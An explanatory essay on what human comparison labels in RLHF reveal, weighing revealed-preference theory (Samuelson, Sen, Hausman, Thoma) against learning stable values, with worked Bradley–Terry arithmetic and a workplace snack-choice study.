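# Revealed Choices or Stable Values: What to Learn from Human Comparison Data

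## What a comparison label is, and two things it could tell us

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. It became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgements, train a second model on them to score any answer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. Much of what people want from a chatbot is hard to specify, such as a clear explanation, a kind tone or a decent poem.

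Developers often say that the method teaches a system human preferences, and sometimes that it teaches human values. These are different claims. On one view, a person's choices are their preferences, and the goal is to learn those choices. On another, the choices are imperfect evidence of values that stay the same when the setting changes, and the goal is to infer those values. Economists and philosophers were debating this long before chatbots existed.

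### One comparison

Lambert gives a small example in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook. In February 2025, two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets about a fish who finds new joys every day. The other rhymed loosely and used the old story that a goldfish has three seconds of memory. Which poem is better?

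There is no answer key, so a person, whom we call the rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler"), has to read both poems and pick one. If the rater picks the couplets, the comparison label records that one choice, along with the prompt and the two poems.

A comparison label carries very little information. The rater may have liked the rhymes or may have heard the memory joke too often, and the label is the same either way. Some projects also collect reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, includes the rater's justification of each choice in a sentence or two. But the standard way of training on comparisons, described below, uses only which response won.

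The label is also relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense; it only beat the alternative shown. Both poems could be bad, or both answers to a factual question could be wrong, and one would still win.

The main reason to collect comparison labels, even though each one records so little, is that people find judging easier than writing. Many raters who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can tell which of two is better, and the same is true of explanations and summaries.

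### From labels to a trained chatbot

The usual template comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. The team started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but was not very good at doing what a user asked, and hired about 40 contractors as raters.

First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A higher number means the raters would have been more likely to prefer that answer.

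The last step was reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own outputs. The chatbot wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of the human raters, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues report that these prompts had no human labels.

Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The raters who supplied the training data also did much of the grading, which could have made the result circular, so Ouyang and colleagues checked with a second group who had produced no training data. That group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The reward model had therefore learned something that other people shared, though those people were also contractors doing the same task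 for the same company.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides the later training of a language model into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Comparisons matter most for tasks whose results can't be checked. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can mark right or wrong. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, a technique called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the same kind of label, so any uncertainty about what a label means applies to it too.

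### From wins to scores

A label is a win or a loss, while a reward model puts out a number. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. As A's score rises further above the other, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

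The formula can also be used to calculate score gaps from win rates. If A wins 70% of the time, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to another score.

Training finds the gap by penalising bad predictions. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual verdict. In the 70% case, a gap of 0 (a coin toss) gives an average penalty of 0.69 per label, and a gap of 0.85 gives 0.61. A gap of 2, which corresponds to A winning 88% of the time, gives 0.73, because the penalty is large for the three labels in ten that went to B. The average penalty is lowest when the gap reproduces the win rate.

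In practice, only a few people judge each pair. Wang and colleagues used three to five. The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a score. It is trained on all the pairs together, so a poem's score depends on what kind of writing won in the other comparisons. The formula can then predict the results of comparisons that no one made. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the score gaps add up to about 1.69, so A should beat C about 84% of the time.

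The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one underlying strength, and treats the observed choices as a noisy reflection of it. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well. But a 70% win rate could have several causes. Seven raters in ten might firmly prefer the couplets while the other three firmly prefer the looser poem. Or every rater might be close to indifferent. Or each rater might like couplets in the morning and looser verse at night, with seven of the ten sessions held in the morning. The model gives a gap of 0.85 in all three cases. When choices vary for a reason that is missing from the data, the model treats that variation as noise.

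### Revealed preference, stated preference and stable value

A revealed preference is a ranking inferred from what a person chooses, with no claim about what is in their mind. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938 as a way to study consumers without measuring their satisfaction. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets and takes the first, the first is revealed preferred to the second, and the economist need not ask why. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) states the corresponding aim for an AI system: "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer."

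A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked, for example in a survey. Unlike a purchase, the answer doesn't commit them to spending money. A person can tell a pollster that they would pay more for greener electricity and never have to do so.

A stable value is something a person cares about across settings that explains why their choices vary from one setting to another. For example, a rater might pick the long answer to a question about a medicine and the short answer to a question about boiling an egg. This rater doesn't consistently prefer long or short answers, but wanting enough information to act safely, without having to read more than that, would explain both choices.

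A person can have values in the ordinary sense without having stable ones. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) uses a common definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". It says that values vary across cultures, individuals and contexts, and that people may struggle to put their own into words. Whether anyone's values are stable enough to explain their choices is therefore a factual question.

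A comparison label is, by origin, a stated preference. The rater says which poem is better but does not have to live with the choice, and in most cases did not write the prompt and has no use for the answer. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own procedure as aligning the model to the "stated preferences" of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and they distinguish this from any broader notion of human values.

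In form, though, the label looks just like the shopper's choice. The rater picks one of two options, and the dataset records only that pick. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) accordingly places RLHF in the revealed preference tradition, and argues that developers who substitute preferences for values are relying on that theory, whether or not they know it. On that account, RLHF would align a system with human values if the economists' assumptions held, the first being that preferences adequately represent values.

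Both descriptions are fair, so both ways of using the labels are tempting. Because a label has the form of a choice, one could fit the choices and stop there, as Samuelson's economist would. But the label also comes from a person reporting a judgement, and people have reasons for their judgements, so it seems natural to ask what those reasons were and whether they would carry over to another case. The label alone can't settle how it should be used, since it contains no reasons and usually little about the setting.

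### Cake in one setting, fruit in another

The difficulty is easier to see in a simpler choice than the one between two poems. A person offered cake or fruit chooses cake in one setting and fruit in another.

The case is made up, but people do behave like this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some snacks were healthy, such as apples, and others unhealthy, such as Mars bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks. Their hunger when they chose was a poor guide to how hungry they would be in a week, but it still affected their choices.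 Infante and colleagues see no good reason for the difference, but they add that this doesn't settle whether the apple or the Mars bar is the more rational choice.

A system might treat the choices of cake and fruit as two preferences, one for each setting, or as evidence of a single thing that the person cares about in both.

Fitting a model to the labels does not settle which of the two things they tell us. If we enter the two choices as two labels on one pair and leave out the setting, the score gap that minimizes the loss is zero. The fitted model then gives cake a probability of one half in every setting, including the two where we know what the person chose. If we include the setting in the prompt, the model can fit both choices, with cake ahead in the first setting and fruit ahead in the second. This is an improvement, but it still leaves open what the person would want in a third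 setting.

### Scoring where no rater was asked

This matters mainly because developers train reward models to score answers that no rater has compared. For InstructGPT, that meant scoring every answer the chatbot wrote in the reinforcement-learning stage. If developers only needed the verdicts raters had already given, they could look them up without training a model.

The model that produced those answers also changed during training. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons involved outputs from models at the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then pushed the chatbot towards outputs that scored well. Developers can collect new labels on the newer outputs and repeat the cycle, as OpenAI did to some extent, but between rounds the reward model scores text from a model whose outputs most of the raters never saw. Lambert makes the wider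 point that the labels are few relative to the complexity of what they have to represent.

The two readings of a label lead to different systems when choices have to be extended to new settings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* observes that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people encounter in real life. A developer who learns only what people chose therefore needs some other basis for extending those choices, and the most obvious is similarity between the new settings and the old ones. A developer who looks for a stable value behind the choices has a principled way to extend them, provided that the value exists and the labels are enough to identify it. If either condition fails, the system will act on a value the person does not hold.

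The gap between the two grows the longer an assistant works for someone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) asks how to build a system that assists a person over an extended period, rather than one aligned with a user in a single context. An assistant that orders the cake-and-fruit person's groceries for a year will have to shop for weekday lunches, birthdays and a visit to the dentist. It must decide what to buy each time, though the two recorded choices may cover none of these occasions.

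## The case for taking choices as the preferences

Economists have a method for predicting new choices from a few recorded ones that starts without considering the chooser's values. In the 1930s, economists usually explained what people buy by supposing that each shopper ranks goods by the satisfaction ("utility") they give. Paul Samuelson's aim in 1938 was "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" (quoted in Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). He wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from conditions on behaviour that anyone could check against a record of purchases.

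### A test for consistent choice

The best known of these conditions is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses x when y is available, then that person never chooses y from a menu that contains x, where a menu is the set of options on offer. Checking this takes a list of menus and choices and nothing else. Suppose someone makes four choices in a canteen:

| On offer | Chosen | Preference revealed | Fits the choices above it? |
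|---|---|---|---|
| cake, fruit | cake | cake over fruit | (first choice) |
| fruit, crisps | fruit | fruit over crisps | yes |
| cake, crisps | cake | cake over crisps | yes |
| cake, fruit, crisps | fruit | fruit over cake and crisps | no |

The choice from the full menu breaks the axiom because the person took fruit when cake was available, after taking cake from a menu that contained fruit. If they had taken cake from the full menu, all four choices would be consistent.

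*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives an equivalent condition for people who pick one thing at a time, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the option someone chooses from a menu is still there after other options are removed, they should choose it again. The person who chose fruit from the three snacks breaks this condition, because they no longer choose it once the crisps are gone. The crisps affected the choice even though the person never chose them.

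### What consistency buys

Rubinstein and Salant state that if the set of options is finite and we know what a person would pick from every possible menu, the choices satisfy the condition exactly when the person always picks the highest available item in some fixed ranking. In the consistent version of the canteen table, that ranking is cake, fruit, crisps. For consistent choices among ten snacks, a single ranking predicts the choice from all 1,013 possible menus of two or more. We can also assign numbers to cake, fruit and crisps, such as 3, 2 and 1, and describe the person as maximizing the number. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

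Without choices from every possible menu, the weak axiom may not guarantee a ranking. Suppose the canteen only ever offers two snacks at a time, and the person takes cake over fruit, fruit over crisps, and crisps over cake. No two of these choices conflict under the weak axiom, since no pair of snacks comes up twice, yet no ranking fits all three. A menu with all three snacks would expose the problem, because whichever snack the person took, one of the earlier choices would contradict it. Comparison datasets consist mostly of pairs, so the weak axiom is too weak a test for them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom, which rules out such cycles of any length.

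Sydney Afriat then showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Beck notes the irony that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying the tools for calculating it. Economists now use those tools to predict choices from menus that nobody has observed. They pick a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, fit the parameters to the observed choices, and apply the fitted function to the new menus. Reward models are trained and used in much the same way.

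### From noisy choices to the Bradley–Terry formula

The resemblance becomes exact once we allow for noise. The same person may choose cake from the same menu on two days out of three, which violates the weak axiom. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce dealt with this by applying the consistency condition to choice probabilities instead of individual choices. Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on the menu, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. Confusingly, this property is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

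Suppose a person choosing from the full menu takes cake 60% of the time, fruit 30% and crisps 10%. The odds of cake over fruit are two to one. If the canteen runs out of crisps, those odds must stay the same, so the person now takes cake 67% of the time and fruit 33%.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows in a few steps. Use crisps as a yardstick, and give each snack a weight v equal to its odds against crisps. That makes 6 for cake, 3 for fruit and 1 for crisps. Because the odds between two snacks never change, the ratio of their weights gives the right odds in every menu. The probabilities within a menu have to add up to 1, so

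P(x chosen from a menu) = v(x) / (sum of v over everything on the menu)

For a menu of two, A and B, this is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). Now write each weight as the exponential of a score, v = exp(r), and divide the top and bottom by exp(r(A)):

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The scores are the logarithms of the weights, about 1.79 for cake, 1.10 for fruit and 0 for crisps. The gap of 0.69 between cake and fruit reproduces the 67%.

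Fitting a reward model looks a lot like estimating revealed preferences from noisy choices. The model's scores take the place of the preference ranking, and neither procedure requires the modeller to know why people chose as they did.

Luce's axiom can fail, however. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that it goes wrong when two options are near copies. Adding a second, identical slice of cake to the menu changes the weights to 6, 6, 3 and 1, which lowers the predicted chance of fruit from 30% to 19%. But a person who doesn't care which slice they get would presumably still choose fruit as often as before. This problem can't arise when people compare only two answers, but their choices can still break the formula's rule that score gaps add up from one pair to the next.

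Pooling can break that rule even when every rater is perfectly consistent. For example, one rater might rank cake over fruit over crisps, a second fruit over crisps over cake, and a third crisps over cake over fruit. Each rater's choices pass Samuelson's and Houthakker's tests. But in the pooled data, cake beats fruit, fruit beats crisps, and crisps beat cake, each two times in three. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these results are all equal, so the fitted model predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair, although no rater is indifferent between any two options. A reward model trained on many people's labels uses Samuelson's method of inferring preferences from choices, but his theory is about one chooser, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the model.

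### The case in its defenders' terms

The simplest argument for treating choices as the preferences is that choices can be observed. A developer has a record of the raters' verdicts but must infer what the raters care about, and that inference may be wrong. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, the developer doesn't need the inference. Beck, who rejects this theory, accepts that it makes attributing preferences to people safer, but replies that this safety is worth little if the preferences don't predict or explain anything.

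Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, turned the point into an argument about what economics is for. They were responding to neuroeconomics, a field that brings brain scans and similar measurements into the study of decisions. Economists build their models to explain choices, the argument runs, so evidence about anything else can neither confirm nor refute those models. A post on the economics site Econlib (2006) offers a comparison: nobody could disprove a theorem about prime numbers with a study of the common cat. (The post calls this perfectly sensible as far as it goes, and complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.)

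The argument has some force when applied to raters. Suppose an eye-tracking study found that raters read only the first paragraph of each answer. A follower of Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the scores summarize the raters' verdicts, not how they read, and that the study doesn't change those verdicts. The study might suggest adding a variable to the model, such as the quality of the opening, but only better predictions of choices would justify including it.

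Economists disagree about how closely their own field follows this rule. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure. Rubinstein and Salant give an example from game theory. Two players each pick a or b. Both like it best when both pick a, next best when both pick b, and least when they differ. A player's moves can reveal a preference for matching the other player, but not a preference for both picking a over both picking b, because neither player controls the other's move and so neither ever chooses between those two outcomes. Yet economists routinely say that both players are worse off when both pick b than when both pick a.

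The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a more modest position in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She leaves the mental causes of choice out of decision theory because they vary so much. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs much from ours. A theory that treats the mental causes of choice as a black box can cover all of these cases, as long as the choices are consistent. Likewise, one rater may weigh two answers line by line while another goes by first impressions, and a developer who wants only to predict their verdicts can use one formula for both.

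Beck answers that a theory can be this general without reducing preferences to choices. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causes and effects and leaves open what it is made of. On that view, a preference is a real inner state that causes choices, but we can attribute it to someone without knowing how it works. I find it hard to see how Thoma's argument from variety could counter this, and the remaining dispute is then whether positing the inner state improves our explanations.

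There is also a moral argument about who gets to decide. A modeller who corrects people's choices has to replace their judgement with someone else's, usually the modeller's own. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) show how much can be ranked without such corrections, even when choices conflict. Roughly, they rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the canteen table, the person never takes crisps when cake or fruit is on offer, so both rank above crisps. The person sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so the method leaves those two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules choice. However, it gives no answer in the cases where people most want one, including the choice between cake and fruit in different settings.

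### Choosing one thing and preferring another

In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that choosing and preferring are different things. People act on promises, rules and loyalties as well as on what they would like to happen. Sen used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. If both stay silent because each thinks it wrong to let the other down, an observer who infers preferences from behaviour will conclude that neither wants the shorter sentence he could get by confessing, even though both do.

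Choices can also differ from preferences for more mundane reasons. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and takes the top one, candidate A's, without considering the contents. An observer mistakenly infers that the person thinks A is the better candidate.

Defenders reply that "preference" in economics is a technical term. Beck explains that an economist who tells a waiter she prefers red wine can mean that she likes it more, yet use the same word at work for a pattern of choice. On this reading, Sen's argument is right but applies only to the ordinary meaning.

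If, as this reply holds, "she prefers fruit" only means that she chooses fruit, then her preference can't explain why she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this complaint assumes the wrong view of explanation. On the view she recommends, we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few patterns, and a single ranking that fits a person's choices from a thousand menus does that.

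Beck supports this point with an example from Thoma. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to calm her nerves. If we observe her only on ordinary days, a ranking of coffee above tea perfectly summarizes the choices we see. But the ranking is false as a claim about what produces those choices, because it rules out that a meeting would make a difference. Someone who claims only to summarize has made no mistake, but has no reason to expect the summary to hold before a meeting. Similarly, a developer who only summarizes raters' choices has no reason to expect the summary to hold when a chatbot begins to write answers unlike those the raters saw.

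### The guest who never takes the largest slice

Sen's later example of a polite guest shows that someone can break the weak axiom without being confused. Offered a small and a medium slice of cake, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. The guest has now chosen small over medium and medium over small, which breaks the axiom. Both choices make sense because the guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the biggest piece.

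Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, answer by describing the options more fully. They treat an option as a bundle of properties, some of which, such as "not the largest piece offered", depend on what else is on the plate. A medium slice that is the largest on the plate is then a different option from a medium slice that isn't, so the guest's choices no longer contradict each other. The guest prefers any slice that is not the largest to the one that is, and prefers bigger slices among the rest. The ranking also lets us predict that the guest will move up to the large slice if the host adds an extra-large one.

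This works well for the guest, but it could excuse almost any choice. We could remove the inconsistency in the canteen table the same way, by treating "fruit when crisps are on offer" as a separate snack. Dietrich and List acknowledge that the fewer properties the modeller allows, the fewer patterns of choice the model can explain, so any list of properties is a hypothesis about how the person sees the options. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he ate, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. A preference that never shifted with context would have to rank complete states of the world. At that level of detail hardly any option comes up twice, and choices can no longer contradict each other.

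Preference data can include choices like the polite guest's. The InstructGPT team split each rater's ranking of several outputs into pairs for training. If a rater ranked an answer lower because it was the longest in the set, the pairs record the lower ranking but not that the answer was the longest. Splitting the ranking does no harm if raters judge each answer independently of the others in the set, as the axiom assumes.

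### The rater who believes a false answer

Hausman's main argument against revealed preference theory is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and one answer names Sydney and the other Canberra. A rater who believes Sydney is the capital picks the first. The comparison label then ranks a false answer over a true one, though the rater wanted the true one and thought they had picked it.

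The mistake also matters for prediction. Beck cites Thoma's case of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will wrongly predict what Sam eats next. Likewise, a rater who learns which city is Australia's capital will reverse their verdict, even though what they want from an answer hasn't changed.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of this but argues that the concession is small. In her view, revealed preference theorists should include beliefs in the description of the options but can leave motives out. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions. The description must be consistent with what the person believes about the options, and it must include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. The rater's choice of "an answer I take to be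 correct" over "an answer I take to be wrong" meets both conditions, since the description matches what they believed and they would have switched had they believed otherwise. Under that description, the choice reveals a preference for correct answers.

Hausman doubts that the theory is still tenable after the concession. He uses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, who treats preferences as dispositions that depend on belief. Vincent goes to the pizzeria Bella Napoli because he likes it best. Tony goes there because he wrongly believes that Pizza Vesuvio, which he prefers, is closed. On Thoma's account they have made different choices, since Tony chose from fewer options, but nobody watching them walk in could tell. Beck adds that the condition about features reintroduces motives. The obvious reason why a feature changes someone's choice is that the person cares about it, so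 listing the features that matter already involves saying what the person cares about.

Even if Thoma is right about the theory, her reply depends on knowing what the rater believed, which most comparison datasets don't record. Written justifications like those in HelpSteer3-Preference could supply some of this information, and so could a fact-checker. But both require evidence beyond the choice itself to determine what the rater was choosing between.

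### A summary of behaviour, or a guide to what is good

Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who has a clear idea of what would make them happy but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that would make them least happy. The person's choices are consistent and satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. A ranking represents these choices, and an economist could use it to predict every future one. But the ranking reverses the order of what would make the person happy, so anyone who used it to choose them a present would pick the worst one.

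As a summary of behaviour, revealed preference survives the objections fairly well, though it needs a sensible description of the options and is reliable only in settings like those already observed. Treating it as a guide to what is good for the chooser requires a further premise. *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides by Pesendorfer, lists among the opposing camp's claims that welfare economics can't rest on behaviour, because behaviour and well-being are distinct. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that "welfare" in economics is itself defined by what people would choose, but this settles only how the word is used, and people can still be unhappy with what they choose. Another answer is that people have a right to make their own mistakes. That is a serious argument for a shopper, who bears the consequences of the choice, but a weaker one for a rater, whose verdict shapes what somebody else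 will read.

When a developer trains a chatbot to get higher scores, the scores are no longer used only to predict what raters will pick. They also shape what the chatbot tells users. If misinformed raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a high score for that answer accurately predicts their choice, but training the chatbot to raise its score rewards it for giving users the same wrong answer.

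## The case for learning stable values, tested on cake or fruit

A developer who wants a system to act on people's values has to explain how the same values could lead a person to choose cake in one setting and fruit in another. Suppose Nora takes cake at a colleague's birthday party and fruit at her desk on an ordinary afternoon, and both were available each time.

Nora is an invented example. The most similar published example is Joe, a cafeteria customer in the paper by Infante and colleagues. Joe takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter, and would even pay a little extra for it. Infante and colleagues adapted the cafeteria from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who used it to argue that whoever arranges the food can't avoid influencing what people eat. The important difference between the two examples is that a birthday party might well give Nora a reason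 to eat cake, while the cake's position doesn't affect Joe's health or enjoyment.

### Four explanations for two choices

If the party was in March and the afternoon at her desk was in June, Nora's taste may have changed in between. To check, we would have to observe her at another party. If she takes fruit there too, a change of taste explains her choices better than the setting does. If she goes back to cake at every party and fruit on every working afternoon, a lasting change of taste explains very little. The order of the observations matters as much as their number, because someone who watched ten parties and then ten afternoons could not tell a change of taste from an effect of the setting.

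One of the choices may have been a mistake. Perhaps Nora is allergic to nuts and thought the fruit salad at the party contained some. We can test this by telling her that it doesn't and offering it again. A lapse of self-control is harder to establish, because Nora knew what she was eating. It would help to know what she planned that morning, whether she regretted her choice later, and whether she takes steps to avoid temptation, such as arriving after the cake has gone. But her plans and regrets are also judgements, made at other times, and we would still need a reason to trust them over the one she made with the cake in front of her.

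*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) approaches such cases by inferring preferences from behaviour on several occasions. In one experiment, 50 people saw several episodes of an agent's behaviour and judged whether the agent preferred a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. The paper proposes that AI systems weigh many models of the agent at once, including ones in which the agent errs, and stay uncertain about both the preferences and the errors while the behaviour is ambiguous. Given only two choices from Nora, such a system should remain very uncertain.

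A third possibility is that Nora faced two different choices. Eating cake at a birthday party is a way to celebrate with a colleague, which eating cake at her desk normally isn't. To test this explanation, the colleague could bring two slices of birthday cake to Nora's desk and sit down to eat one. If Nora takes the other, she probably chose cake at the party because she wanted to share it with her colleague, and the party itself mattered less.

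Finally, Nora may care about the same things throughout, while the setting changes how much of each a snack provides. Suppose she cares equally about enjoyment, health and company. The arbitrary scores below show how this could work.

| | Enjoyment | Health | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake at the party | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Fruit at the party | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Cake at the desk | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
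| Fruit at the desk | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Nora takes cake at the party and fruit at the desk, though what she cares about hasn't changed. The scores also predict what she'll do elsewhere. At a party where all the other guests are eating fruit, the three points for company go to fruit, so fruit scores 8 and cake scores 3. If she takes cake there too, that would be evidence against this explanation.

This explanation overlaps with the idea that birthday cake is a different thing from desk cake. Both imply that Nora got something at the party that she couldn't get at her desk. But only this explanation tells us what to expect at the party with fruit, because it names company as the difference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related complaint about the word "preference", which it calls an extremely thin concept. A preference is just an ordering of two options, and it could stand for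 a disposition to choose, a liking or an overall judgement. Economists usually treat a utility function as a summary of preferences. As a first step beyond this thin concept, the paper suggests treating it as something that generates them, as the totals in the table do for Nora.

### Snacks ordered a week ahead

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) reports the full results of the workplace snack experiment, the closest field evidence to Nora's case. The 200 employees worked in banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. The healthy snacks were fruit, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts.

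The researchers varied the time of delivery as well as the time of choosing, which made four groups of 50. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack:

| When they chose | For delivery after lunch | For delivery in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Just after lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Late afternoon | 44% | 78% |

Moving the delivery to the late afternoon raised the share of unhealthy choices by 30 to 34 percentage points. A stable value can easily explain this, because a person who wants to avoid being hungry benefits more from a Mars bar at five o'clock than straight after lunch.

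Having people choose in the late afternoon raised the share by 18 to 22 points. The same explanation doesn't work here, because the hour of ordering doesn't affect how hungry anyone will be a week later. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the effect to an "empathy gap" between a person's present and future selves. They say people who are hungry now find it hard to imagine not being hungry. So one effect in the table looks like a constant value in changing circumstances, while this somewhat smaller one looks like an error.

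The comparison with Nora has two weaknesses. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it. Each cell of the table also covers different people, so the results show differences between groups but not that any one employee would have chosen differently at another hour.

The second half of the study followed the same people. A week later, the researchers came back at the promised time and told everyone they could have any snack they liked. The study's figures imply that about 70 of the 99 employees who had ordered fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

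Read and van Leeuwen explain this with a model in which people overweight whatever is immediate. Suppose a healthy snack brings 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while an unhealthy one brings 100 at once and 100 later. Suppose also that people count any benefit that isn't immediate at half its size. When they order a week ahead, nothing is immediate, so they halve everything:

Healthy: (25 + 200) / 2 = 112.5
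Unhealthy: (100 + 100) / 2 = 100

When the snacks arrive, they halve only the later benefits:

Healthy: 25 + 200/2 = 125
Unhealthy: 100 + 100/2 = 150

The choice reverses although none of the benefits has changed. But the arithmetic gives no reason to consider the halving a fault. Read and van Leeuwen compare the employees to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong their desire is, but they are willing to demand self-control only of their future selves.

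So a good test for Nora is to take her order for both occasions a week in advance. If she orders cake for the party and fruit for the desk, a lapse of self-control is unlikely to explain her behavior, since she made the same choices with no cake in sight. If she orders fruit for both and then eats cake at the party, a lapse is much more plausible.

We could also vary the snacks and Nora's hunger together. *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010) describes such a design, in which hungry and sated people chose between pairs of snacks that differed in how much the person liked them, in portion size and in delay. A researcher can use such data to estimate how much weight people give each feature when hungry and when sated, and so whether hunger leads them to care less about taste and more about quantity.

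### The argument from generalisation

The general argument for learning stable values runs as follows:

1. Whatever a system learns must apply in settings that nobody sampled.
2. How often people choose each option changes with the setting.
3. Whatever explains those changes carries over to new settings.
4. So the system should learn whatever explains the changes.

A canteen that serves the same weekday lunch to the same people can count what they take, but most systems that act on people's behalf have to go beyond the sampled settings, as InstructGPT's reward model did. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the wider difficulty the value generalization problem and doubts that statistics about other people can solve it. High earners may be more likely to prefer opera to country music, but many situations are so personal that no precedent in the population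 will predict what someone wants.

The Amsterdam employees are good evidence that choices change with the setting, at least for snacks. Raters comparing two answers may be different, because they aren't choosing something to satisfy their hunger.

The argument is weakest where it infers that whatever explains the changes in a person's choices will carry over to new settings, and that a system should therefore learn it. Joe takes whatever is most prominent in the cafeteria. This rule explains his choices well and carries over to every cafeteria he will ever visit, so a system that learned it would predict his lunches well. But Joe doesn't care about prominence, so a system that used the rule to order his lunch would be imitating a quirk of his attention. The argument supports learning anything that predicts choices in new settings, including errors. It supports learning values only with the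 further premise that the explanation is something the person cares about.

Sometimes this extra premise is safe. Infante and colleagues describe retail energy markets in which suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier when the tariffs are complicated, but hardly anyone would deny wanting to pay less for the same energy. A system that helps them should learn that they want low bills and ignore their confusion. The example works because everyone can agree on how to rank bills by size, while there is no agreed ranking of cake and fruit.

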